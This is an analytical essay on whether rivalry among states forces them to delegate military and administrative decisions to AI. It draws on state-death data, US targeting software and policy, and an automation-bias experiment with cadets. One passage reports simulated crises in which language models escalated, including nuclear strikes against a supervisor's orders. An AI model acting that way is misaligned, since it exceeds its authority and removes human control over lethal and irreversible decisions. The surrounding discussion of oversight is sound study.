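# Interstate Rivalry and the Delegation of Military and Government Decisions to AI

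## The claim that rivalry forces states to hand decisions to AI

Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence argue that rivalry between states leaves governments no real choice but to delegate to AI systems a growing share of the decisions that officers and officials now make. This is the compulsion argument. Delegation means letting an AI system make a decision that a person used to make, either formally or in effect, as when an officer approves every target the software proposes. If the argument is sound, the good intentions of any one government will make little difference, because keeping people in charge will make that government less secure.

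*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the fuller statements of this claim, though it covers more than war. It argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden AI takeover, because machines become the more competitive choice in one role after another. It also argues that states have served their citizens tolerably well largely because they needed them as taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and that a state that can fill those roles with AI needs its citizens less.

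Kulveit and colleagues list three incentives for states to hand decisions to AI. The first is geopolitical competition. A country that keeps people in charge of its defense, economic planning or regulators could end up at "a significant disadvantage" against states willing to give AI more power, and early movers stand to gain in military applications, economic planning and diplomacy. The second is administrative efficiency, since AI systems work around the clock and may in the long run cost less than bureaucrats. The third is that rulers gain control. An AI system, if they can control it at all, does not take bribes, build its own power base or refuse an order on grounds of conscience.

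Of these, only geopolitical competition requires rivals. A government without rivals would still want cheaper clerical work and more obedient police. So even rapid adoption of AI by ministries and police forces does not show that rivalry caused it.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026) make the military case more strongly in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, which applies the reasoning of Kulveit and colleagues to armed forces. They argue that military leaders who compare human-controlled systems with faster and possibly cheaper AI "will inevitably conclude" that AI should replace the human operators, and that failing to adopt it may look irresponsible. They regard this as a danger and want arms control to prevent it. Some officials start from much the same premises and reach the opposite conclusion. On 9 January 2026 the US Department of War (2026) issued an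 AI strategy under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". In the strategy, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, called military AI a race and told commanders that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", a passage quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. (Alignment is the fit between what an AI system does and what people want it to do.) The passage is about the speed of adoption and does not delegate any particular decision to AI, but it treats delay as more dangerous than error, which the compulsion argument also has to assume.

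### Anarchy, and states as firms

This argument rests on what scholars of international relations call anarchy, by which they mean the absence of any government above states, not disorder. Firms can take a contract dispute to court and rely on the authorities to enforce the ruling, but states in a border dispute have no court that can make the loser comply, and no police to call if one of them invades. Each state has to protect itself or find allies who will help. A state that lets its army grow obsolete therefore risks attack in a way that an unarmed person in a well-policed town does not.

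The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz built a theory on this condition in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He compared states with firms in a market, arguing that a state must promote its security or risk decline and destruction, much as a firm must earn profits or risk bankruptcy. Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, traces the comparison to economists writing around 1950, when evidence was growing that managers did not, and perhaps could not, make the calculations that economic theory attributed to them. Armen Alchian and Stephen Enke answered that this need not matter, because firms that happen to do profitable things survive and grow whatever their managers believe, and in time the market looks as if everyone in it had calculated. Enke gave the example of houseflies found indoors on a cold night, which are no cleverer than the flies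 freezing outside.

Waltz applied the same reasoning to states. Mearsheimer (2009), in *Reckless States and Realism*, stresses how little rationality Waltz required of them. In Waltz's account, states often ignore the logic of the balance of power and suffer for it. This is attractive to writers on AI because they need not show that presidents or generals want to delegate, or understand what they are delegating. They need only show that states that delegate prosper and the others lose out. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, had already made the case for companies, comparing a business that keeps human labor with a clothing maker that insists on manual looms. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that firms that maintain strict human oversight could fall behind "to the point of becoming uncompetitive".

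One problem with comparing states to firms is that firms often go bankrupt, while states seldom disappear. Waltz replied, as Rendall reports it, by pointing to industries dominated by a few large firms. These firms rarely go bankrupt, but their fortunes rise and fall, and the fitter ones more often reach the top. Rendall thinks this is a good reply but notes that it means states are competing for rank rather than existence. He argues that survival is easy, since Norway, Niger and North Korea all manage it, but that it is hard to survive as a great power, one of the few states that shape the international system. Sweden, Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands all stopped being great powers but survived while stronger states collapsed. If he is right, a reluctant state might lose its influence in the competition over AI but still survive.

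The comparison with firms also conflates two ways a practice can spread. In selection by elimination, states that lack the practice cease to exist and those that have it remain. When the small island state of Melos refused to submit to Athens in 416 BC, the Athenians destroyed it, which also ended its policy of defiance. In selection by learning, states adopt what seems to work before anyone destroys them. In Rendall's example, Napoleonic France used modern nationalism to conquer half of Europe, and Germany copied that nationalism and later surpassed France. Waltz called such imitation "socialization", but it is clearer to call the deliberate copying of another state's military practice "emulation" and to keep "socialization" for cases where a state adopts something because a proper state or army is supposed to have it.

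Elimination works regardless of what anyone believes, but learning depends on the judgment of officials, who must notice a rival's success, work out what caused it and decide how much of it to copy. If a neighbor wins a border war with drones that select their own targets, a general staff could conclude that it needs the software, that it needs many cheap drones, or that its own air defenses were inadequate. It could also buy the software and keep its own rules about who gives the order to fire.

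### The premises

Set out in full, the compulsion argument runs as follows.

1. Rivals can impose grave losses on a state.
2. States that delegate more decisions to AI gain an edge over states that delegate fewer.
3. A state that falls behind is either eliminated or copies the leader first.
4. No domestic brake holds against this pressure.
5. The pressure spreads from weapons to command, intelligence and civil administration.

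Few dispute that rivals can do grave harm, though how much and to whom depends on geography, allies and nuclear weapons. States can also fear their rivals more than the danger warrants. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), when one country develops a new military AI capability, others feel they must quickly match it and come under pressure to cut corners on testing and oversight. The argument that rivalry compels states to delegate decisions to AI overlaps here with the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond in kind.

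The claim about an edge holds only if the advantage comes from delegating decisions to AI, rather than merely from having it. A headquarters might use AI to sort every report it receives and still leave each decision to an officer. Delegation gives an edge over this arrangement only if the officer is the bottleneck, so that removing him gains something that better software alone would not. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how using AI might turn into delegating to it without anyone deciding to delegate. AI systems sift battlefield data faster than officers can, commanders come to rely on automated judgments, and human review shrinks to a reflexive click of "accept, accept, accept".

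Delegating decisions to AI also gives a state no edge if the AI's mistakes outweigh the benefits, as they would if it started a war the state did not want. Fujimoto and Benz, who think that military leaders will inevitably favor AI, themselves report experiments from 2024 in which five language models played national decision-makers in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly. Those models are long out of date, but a 2025 study of twelve newer ones had similar results, including nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. A general who took such results seriously could reasonably keep his human operators, so the claim that leaders will "inevitably" favor AI is too strong.

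According to the third premise, a state that falls behind its rivals is either eliminated or imitates them, so the premise covers both kinds of selection. But Sweden and Portugal fell behind and stayed behind, losing influence while keeping their independence. If that outcome is common, the premise is false as it stands. A weaker version would still hold, in which laggards (states whose armed forces are clearly behind their rivals' in technology or organization) suffer some disadvantage as a result.

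Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that parts of a society keep one another in check, as when states regulate markets and culture influences governments. They answer that the pressures spread from one part to another. Companies that profit from replacing people will spend some of the profit on shaping policy and public opinion, and automating police and armies removes the people who might have refused an order. This is a reason to expect domestic brakes to weaken, but it doesn't establish the premise that no brake holds. One lasting exception under serious threat would count against that premise. Their answer also doesn't cover brakes from abroad. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each nation might do well to insist that its adversaries keep human control over their forces. Such an agreement, if the parties could verify it, would reduce the pressure to delegate at its source.

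The claim has the least support when applied to civil administration, because it is harder to see how slow tax collection would lose a battle than how slow targeting would. Better administration could presumably fund larger forces, but that effect is indirect and slow to reach rivals. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) hypothesizes a more direct link, in which war wears down a country's administration, especially in fragile states with prolonged conflicts. It suggests that AI then becomes an attractive way to fill administrative, intelligence and decision-making posts. The paper concedes that AI might instead strengthen institutions, for example by improving record-keeping and reducing corruption, and that much depends on whether it assists officials or replaces them. Under this hypothesis, a government turns to AI because it lacks working institutions, and may do so without having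 seen any rival gain from it.

### Tempted, penalized or doomed

People who accept all five premises can still mean different things by "forced".

The weakest conclusion is that rivalry tempts states to delegate, giving them a reason to do so but leaving them free to decline. Official strategies, budgets and procurement are relevant here, and Hegseth's memorandum is good evidence for this conclusion. It is not evidence for anything stronger, because officials who believe they are in a race will act as if they are, whether or not slower states come to harm. The temptation need not be greatest for the strongest states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that automated nuclear decision-making might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Even the weakest conclusion would be doubtful if governments with dangerous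 rivals and capable systems showed little interest in delegating, or if states without serious rivals delegated just as fast.

A stronger conclusion is that states that hold back from delegating decisions to AI lose battles, territory, bargaining power or rank. Kulveit and colleagues mean this by a "significant disadvantage", and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say something similar when they advise a state to remain competitive if it "aspires to shape events rather than merely endure them". That advice is conditional, and a state may accept having less influence. One could test the conclusion by comparing similar forces that delegate to different degrees, in the same war if possible, and by looking at what happened to states that were slow to adopt earlier waves of military modernization. The comparison is difficult because states that automate early also tend to have more money and better engineers,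 and either could explain a victory.

The strongest version of the claim is that a state cannot survive without delegating. The American defense analyst Paul Scharre comes close to it in a passage that *The Singularity Warfare* (2025) quotes, but he says only that if AI-driven swarms of drones and robots proved successful, other militaries "could be forced to follow suit to survive". Kulveit and colleagues sound less guarded when they write in their summary that those who resist the pressure "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". But they are referring to decision-makers at all levels, and a minister or general can be replaced while the state survives.

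Evidence on survival has to come from state death, in which a state loses control over its own foreign policy to another state through conquest, occupation, union or break-up. States would have to die often enough for elimination to affect which practices survive, and they would have to die because they lacked the practice in question. The obvious alternative explanation is bad luck with neighbors. Rendall quotes the legal scholar John Setear, who asked whether Switzerland and Sweden had really conducted their foreign policies so much better than Belgium and Norway, which Germany overran in the Second World War.

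A defender of the strongest conclusion can answer that the history of state death is a poor guide because no earlier technology gave as large an edge as advanced AI will. That may be right, but the case then depends on a disputed forecast of how large and lasting one state's lead could become. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who fear that AI could find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, but they also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligent system.

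## What armed forces and intelligence agencies delegate to AI today

Knowing how much states already delegate to AI makes it easier to judge how hard rivalry pushes them to delegate. Official announcements don't help much, because "AI-enabled" can describe anything from a program that forecasts when a helicopter will need a new gearbox to a drone that picks its own target.

Military systems differ in how much they leave to a person. Some only gather and display data, and an officer works out what to do. Others recommend a particular target, route or plan, which an officer accepts or rejects. Still others act under supervision, going ahead unless somebody stops them, and some act alone, when nobody could stop them in time. Letting a system act is plainly delegation, unlike using it only to inform an officer. Recommendations are harder to classify, because they amount to delegation only when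 the officer stops weighing each proposal and rejecting the bad ones.

Delegation also varies by function. A navy may let a gun fire by itself but still have people write every plan. Most of the current debate concerns weapons, the planning and targeting done by command staffs, and intelligence analysis.

### What the systems do

Some weapons have been able to fire on their own, under human supervision, for decades. Many American warships carry Phalanx, a gun that serves as a last defense against missiles. In automatic mode, it can find, track and fire at an incoming missile while a sailor stands by to switch it off. Navies accepted this because a missile leaves them only seconds to respond and because the target is nearly always another machine. Weapons that search for ground targets without an operator are newer and rarer. Ukraine's military intelligence service reported in 2025 that a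 Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself, though an enemy service may have reasons to overstate the threat.

The best-documented system for command staffs is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It applies image recognition to pooled sensor data to help staffs identify targets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, report that twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than two thousand had in the Iraq war. They also report that in the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command used Maven to bring information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, which helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short time. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI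 is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, describes planners who ask the software what to attack and with which weapons, and then have it assemble the strike. Maven therefore recommends actions as well as providing information.

These gains came while commanders still gave the final approval. Most of Maven's advantage seems to come from the work that precedes the decision, which bears on the premise that delegating decisions gives an edge over merely having AI. But faster preparation can also make the human decision the slowest step. An officer who wanted half an hour to think added little delay when preparing a strike took two days, but he accounts for most of the delay when preparation takes five minutes.

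In intelligence analysis, the Israeli army has used two systems in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender, to generate target recommendations and search large databases of suspected combatants. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, has gone further with routine reports. In 2025 its then director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said it had begun to circulate intelligence products that AI had made without human involvement. These products only describe what is there, and people still decide what to do about it, but they rely on the AI's description.

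In October 2026, the Pentagon also announced a pilot program that uses AI to manage the classification of sensitive information (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, 2026). Officials justified it by citing the "dysfunction" of outdated procedures, which they called a danger to the department's mission. This looks more like the efficiency motive that Kulveit and colleagues list than a response to any particular rival.

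Much less is public about China and Russia. Kahn and colleagues write that both, like the United States, are experimenting with decision-support software in their command structures to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it. In 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at a Chinese military college had built an AI commander that directed whole campaigns by itself, but only in laboratory simulations. In February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco presented a self-driving combat-support vehicle that runs on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Neither example shows which decisions Chinese commanders have delegated to AI, and a military that had delegated many would have little reason to disclose it. The argument that the United States must delegate because China already does therefore rests on thin public evidence.

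### The American rule on human judgment

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy from 2012, last revised in January 2023. It tells designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when forces use them. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that the phrase requires a person to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, but not to control it by hand. Once deployed, the weapon may operate by itself. On that reading, an officer could comply by releasing a weapon that selects its own targets in an area he has judged suitable.

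The directive works mainly through review by senior officials. Before formal development begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest-ranking officer. Before forces use it, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The deputy secretary can waive these requirements when there is an urgent military need. Under the defense act for fiscal 2026, the Pentagon must notify Congress in writing within 30 days of any waiver, giving the reasons, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration.

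The exception for urgent military need matters for the compulsion argument because a dangerous rival creates that need. The review could be applied for years in peacetime and then waived in the first month of a war, although Congress would at least be told.

The directive is also limited to weapons, so it does not govern the planning software that American staffs used against Iran. Clark says that extending it to such software would be a "big change". Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on the meaning of "autonomous weapons", the directive's central term.

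The current directive may soon be replaced. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that on 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to produce a new version of the directive within 90 days. That deadline passed in early September, apparently without a published replacement.

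### The Senate committee's framework

A few days after the president's order, the Senate Armed Services Committee put a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI into its version of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the yearly bill that sets defense policy. The framework, described in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), would require that human operators be able to supervise a system, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control through a fail-safe. Operators would need enough data to monitor the system, and it would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon's testing office would check that it performs as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A repository would hold records of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The bill would also bar AI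 from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The records could matter more than the supervision requirement, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer at a screen is supervising anything. If investigators could compare a log of the system's choices with a log of the approvals, they could see how often officers rejected a target and how long they spent on each decision. The Pentagon's budget request would weaken the testing requirement by cutting the testing office by two-thirds.

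According to Liang, the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology. The Republican majority accepted a text that drew mostly on a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. So at least some legislators who want more military AI also support requiring a person who can stop it.

The House Armed Services Committee's version is shorter and defers more to the Pentagon, which it would instruct to revise the directive. But its scope is ambitious. It would cover AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about the use of force, including operational planning and target development, a description that fits Maven fairly well.

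None of this was law at the start of December 2026. The Senate committee had sent its bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. By mid-October the full House had passed a version, but Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, could compare it only with the Senate committee's text. A week later, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, by Allison McManus, still urged lawmakers to include safeguards. On 2 December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon was setting deadlines for the planned command.

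The Pentagon has also adopted AI models before having a common method for judging them. The defense act for fiscal 2026 requires such a method, but Basumallik and colleagues point out that it is not due until June 2027 and that the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems with it. A system counts as major if it has at least 500 users a year within the department, so a powerful model used by forty war planners might not be assessed at all.

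### Limits that AI companies set

Some limits on military AI come from the companies that make it. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with coercive measures that Liang calls unprecedented.

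The dispute over weapons was about fully autonomous systems. Anthropic's limits did not keep Claude out of military operations. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report that American forces used it in January in the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and again on the first day of the war with Iran. Even on fully autonomous weapons, one company's refusal stops a government only if other suppliers also refuse. The president's June memorandum ordered the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to revise their purchasing so that they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors.

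This case bears on the compulsion argument because it shows a domestic constraint under heavy pressure. It is less clear whether rivalry caused that pressure. A defense ministry with no rivals might still object to a supplier restricting how it uses the software.

### Why human approval can be nominal

A person's approval means little if he lacks the time, information or standing to refuse. In Iran, for example, a missile hit a school near a military base on the first day of the war and killed 175 people, most of them young girls. Kevin Baker, a technology scholar whom O'Shaughnessy and Oyer quote, argues that Maven targeted the school because of old data. The site had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, but it no longer was by 2016. Baker blames the people who failed to update the database and those who built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal. If he is right,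 an officer who reviewed the strike would have seen a plausible military target. To catch the error, the officer would have had to doubt the database and check it, which takes the time the system is meant to save.

Clark also worries that AI could remove colleagues from the planning process. In conventional planning, many people with different expertise check one another's work, but he thinks it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached its plan. An intelligence officer or a lawyer who would once have objected halfway through may no longer be involved, leaving the commander to catch every mistake alone at the end.

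Approval can also become nominal when a commander sets a rule in advance. Early press reports about Lavender described operators who had only seconds to review each person the system proposed as a target. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. Even if they are right, a commander sets the required confidence level once, and the system then largely determines who meets it.

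Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and it may get worse as machines get better. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera which found that people made more such errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, can also be deadly. Kahn and colleagues write that the USS Vincennes's combat system correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew overrode the system and shot the aircraft down.

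### An experiment with West Point cadets

Until recently, researchers had hardly tested how prone soldiers are to automation bias. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues invited 529 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to take part in an online experiment, and 236 completed it for a little course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 people who had done the same task in a 2022 survey, which two of the researchers had run in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. To make the two groups roughly alike, they included only survey respondents aged 25 or under who had attended university.

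Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and judged whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy, based on the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. They completed five practice rounds and then ten real ones, in which they had seven or ten seconds to answer and parts of the aircraft were hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could keep or change their first answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in training, and whether the advice was right. They counted switching to a wrong answer on the AI's advice as automation bias, and failing to switch when the AI was right as algorithm aversion.

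In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent. Those percentages appear to include rounds in which the AI was right. When the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes toward AI and background in it, they predicted rates of about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a thoroughly tested adviser as for one still in training, while this difference barely affected the public.

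Algorithm aversion was almost equal, at 44.4 percent for the cadets and 45.1 percent for the public. Kahn and colleagues infer that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them more willing to take good advice. But if the AI was right in about half of the rounds, the cadets' figure would mean that they refused nearly nine-tenths of the good advice they received. More likely, many of them already had the right answer and so had no reason to change it.

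The result on automation bias is firmer, but narrow. The cadets volunteered, were already better at the task in practice (77 percent correct, against 52 percent for the public), and answered three years later than the public did. The researchers do not claim to have proved that military training made the difference. They tested whether people act on bad advice, but not whether people fail to act when a system gives no warning. A cadet could also catch the AI's mistake by looking at a picture for a few seconds, while an officer approving a strike on a building that the database lists as a barracks has no comparable check. The experiment is fair evidence that people do not accept whatever a machine proposes, at least when they can check it quickly. Even so, an 8 percent rate would matter in a campaign with thousands of targets.

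Armed forces and intelligence agencies have delegated the most to AI in intelligence analysis and target selection. AI systems now search the data, propose whom or what to strike and, in at least one American agency, issue finished intelligence products with no analyst involved. People still supervise defensive guns, as they have for decades, and weapons that choose human targets on their own are still rare outside Ukraine. The American forces have hardly delegated the formal decision to strike, though the officer who makes it is less involved in how the target was selected. Decisions at the highest level have been delegated least. No public account of the wars in Gaza or Iran describes software that decided whether to fight, what the campaign was for or when to stop.

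## How often states die, and the decline of conquest after 1945

The third premise of the compulsion argument relies partly on elimination, which can spread a practice only if states without it die often enough. Political scientists have collected enough data on state deaths to check this, at least roughly.

The standard count of state deaths comes from the American political scientist Tanisha Fazal. In *The Return of Conquest?*, Fazal (2022) counts a state as dead only when its loss of control over foreign policy is "formal". When the Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956 and installed a friendlier government, Hungary kept its borders and formal control of its foreign policy, so she treats this as interference rather than conquest. Afghanistan and Iraq did die violently by her definition, because the United States invaded and occupied them, although it did not want their land.

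In *State Death*, Fazal (2008) follows 207 states from 1816 to 2000, of which 66 died, 50 of them violently. Nearly half the states that existed in 1816 have since disappeared, in large part because the small German and Italian states were absorbed into a united Germany and Italy. Between 1816 and 1945 a state died every three years on average, but violent deaths have almost ceased since then. About half of the states that died violently later came back, as Kuwait did within seven months of the Iraqi invasion in 1990.

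In *State Death in the International System*, Fazal (2004) used event history analysis, a statistical method, to estimate how much different characteristics raise or lower a state's chance of dying at any given time. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than other states, even after she controlled for power, alliances and the changes that followed the Second World War. She argues that each rival has a reason to seize the buffer first, because each fears the other will take it and grow stronger, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. Prussia, Austria and Russia divided Poland in this way from 1772 to 1795.

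She also found only a weak link between a state's power and its survival, which counts against the compulsion argument. If strong states survive only slightly more often than weak ones, a modest military gain from AI is unlikely to decide which states survive. This evidence is indirect, because the usual measures of power combine population, industry and the size of the armed forces, and barely reflect how modern an army is. But the finding about buffer states also counts against the argument. Automating its army might make a buffer state harder to invade, but it would not reassure either neighbor about the other.

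### States and firms compared

The political scientist J. C. Sharman compared the death rates of states and firms in *War, selection, and micro-states* (2015). More than one in ten American firms disappear each year, but fewer than one in a thousand states do.

The gap is real, but the figure for states is too low for much of the period. A death rate is the number of deaths divided by the number of state-years, where one state existing for one year counts as one. *State System Membership (v2024)*, a list from the academic data project Correlates of War, gives the dates when each state joined and left the international system. Those memberships add up to roughly 13,500 state-years from 1816 to 2000, about 6,000 of them before 1946. The total for 1946 to 2024 is about 12,000. Dividing Fazal's deaths by state-years gives roughly the following rates.

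| Deaths | Number | State-years | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All deaths, 1816–2000 | 66 | 13,500 | 0.49% |
| Violent deaths, 1816–2000 | 50 | 13,500 | 0.37% |
| Violent deaths without later restoration, 1816–2000 | about 25 | 13,500 | 0.19% |
| One death every three years, 1816–1945 | about 43 | 6,000 | 0.7% |
| Violent deaths, 1946–2024 | fewer than 10 | 12,000 | under 0.1% |

Sharman's figure therefore fits the world since 1945. For the whole period since 1816, it is too low by a factor of about two, even excluding every state that later came back. His broader point still holds, because American firms disappear about fourteen times as often as states did in the more dangerous years before 1946.

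The 10 percent death rate for firms overstates how often bad practice puts them out of business, because most firms that close are small and young, and some close because their owners retire or sell. Comparing it with the death rate of states therefore somewhat exaggerates how much more competitive pressure firms face.

Defenders of the compulsion argument can better reply that few states die because most adapt in time. Death rates alone cannot refute this, just as the small number of hikers who fall off a cliff path does not show that the cliff is harmless. But this reply relies on states learning rather than being eliminated, and learning, as Sharman also argues, requires demanding conditions. The reply also implies that states that failed to adapt should have died in large numbers, and the weak link between power and survival gives little sign of that. Iceland and Costa Rica, for example,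 have no army and are in no evident danger of disappearing.

### What such death rates can select

Suppose that half of the world's states adopt some military practice, and that 0.1 percent of adopters and 0.4 percent of laggards then die each year. Laggards are four times as likely to die, and the average death rate across all states is in line with the historical rates.

At the start there is one adopter for every laggard. The odds in favor of adopters then grow each year by the difference between the two death rates, which is 0.3 percent. To find how long they take to double, one divides the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, by that difference:

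0.693 ÷ (0.004 − 0.001) ≈ 231 years

After 231 years, a third of the surviving states would still lack the practice. A process that reached this point in 2026 would have had to begin in 1795, the year of the last partition of Poland, and few military practices stay useful for that long.

Suppose the annual death rate is 7 percent for firms that adopt and 10 percent for laggards. Laggards are then less than one and a half times as likely to fail, a much smaller relative disadvantage than in the example for states. Yet the odds that a surviving firm is an adopter double in about 23 years (0.693 ÷ 0.03), ten times as fast as for states. The speed of selection depends on the absolute difference between the death rates, which has to be small when both rates are very low.

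The example favors elimination because it starts with half of all states having the practice. If only one in ten has it, adopters take about 730 years to become half of the total. Restoration slows the spread further. If half of the dead states return with their old practices, the difference between the death rates halves, and the odds take 462 years to double. However, some restored states come back with a new kind of army, so their deaths still removed the old practice.

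There are now about three times as many states as before 1945, and many of the new ones took the organization of their armies from a former colonial ruler or a foreign patron. Their arrival probably changed the world's mix of military practices more than the deaths of other states did.

### Polities without recognition

The usual data sets generally count only states with some diplomatic recognition, so they leave out most of the kingdoms, sultanates and confederacies that European empires absorbed. They could therefore be missing exactly the state deaths that would support the compulsion argument.

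*States and their international relations since 1816* (Butcher and Griffiths, 2020) identifies 482 states between 1816 and 2016, more than twice as many as Fazal. Some were short-lived. Dagestan lasted from 1834 to 1859 and Herat from 1829 to 1863, according to *Before Colonization*, an Asian Review of Books review of a later book by the same two researchers. If states lasted thirty years on average, about 3 percent would die each year, several times the rate for Fazal's states before 1945. The true rate was presumably lower, because Dagestan and Herat were unusually short-lived. But Butcher and Griffiths' count of states falls after 1816, which means that more states died than were born.

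*Anomaly and commonplace in European political expansion* (Strang 1991) compares how recognized polities, unrecognized polities and dependencies fared as the European state system spread across the world. Western powers were much less likely to colonize a polity they recognized as sovereign than one they did not. Strang thinks the balance of power explains this poorly and the institutions of the state system explain it better. British policy in India fits his account. As Fazal describes it, Britain signed treaties with Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab that many Indian leaders took as recognition, but it never set up diplomatic missions there. This slight often came before an invasion, and trade agreements with an empire gave little protection.

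European governments may have recognized states that were hard to conquer anyway, since they had good reason to send ambassadors to courts they could not overrun. If so, recognition was partly a sign of strength, and some of the unrecognized polities died for roughly the reason given in the compulsion argument. Colonial expansion is the best historical case for selection by elimination, because the death rate was high and the gap in weapons and organization was often wide. But that gap, between industrial empires and polities outside their diplomatic system, was much wider than the one between most states that now worry about each other's AI.

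Lemke's *How States Die* (2025) counts any state-like body that controls a populated territory, whether or not other states recognize it. Lemke and Crabtree built a data set of the unrecognized ones, which they call "territorial contenders", in *Territorial Contenders in World Politics* (2020). Islamic State was a contender, and Somaliland is one. In a review of Lemke's book, the political scientist Kristian Skrede Gleditsch reports that defeat raises the risk of state death, that conflict often strengthens states, and that many such patterns also hold for contenders. These patterns would be expected if war eliminated the weaker states and contenders.

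Gleditsch nevertheless judges that the findings as a whole fit a rule-based society of states better than they fit realism, Waltz's school. He also calls Lemke's idea of state death unconventional, because it includes cases in which a territorial contender replaces a government. When rebels who hold a province overthrow the government, Lemke records a death, even if no foreign rival was involved and the country still makes its own foreign policy.

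So counting unrecognized polities makes elimination look much more common, but mainly for those polities and mainly in the age of empire. Most governments now deciding how far to use AI in command have the recognition that Strang found so protective. A few important exceptions lack it. Nagorno-Karabakh, a breakaway Armenian-populated region, had governed itself for decades before Azerbaijan took it over in 2023. Taiwan has a capable army and an advanced economy, but few states recognize it, and China claims it. If fear of elimination pushes any government to delegate military decisions to AI, it is more likely to be Taiwan's than Norway's.

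### Why conquest became rare

Fazal attributes the decline in violent state death to a norm against conquest, a shared standard that states do not take one another's territory by force. Woodrow Wilson promoted the norm after the First World War, and the United States helped write it into the UN Charter after the Second. Some governments have absorbed it so deeply that they never consider conquest. Others comply because they have no territorial ambitions, see stability as in their interest or fear punishment. In 1991 an American-led coalition enforced the norm by driving Iraq out of Kuwait, which restored Kuwait as a state.

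If Fazal is right, the norm against conquest has kept badly defended states alive and so weakened selection by elimination. She cites the political scientist Boaz Atzili, who argues that fixed borders freed the rulers of weak states from having to defend them. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he did not need a strong army to hold his frontiers. Under the compulsion argument, a state like his should have modernized or died, but Zaire did neither for decades.

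In a chapter of his book, *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), Lemke finds that state death became less likely after 1945 only for territorial contenders, not for the sovereign states the norm is supposed to protect. He finds no decline among sovereign states because he studies only the developing world. This suggests that much of the decline in Fazal's figures comes from richer countries, where many states died in the two world wars. It also weakens the case for a norm that protects all states equally.

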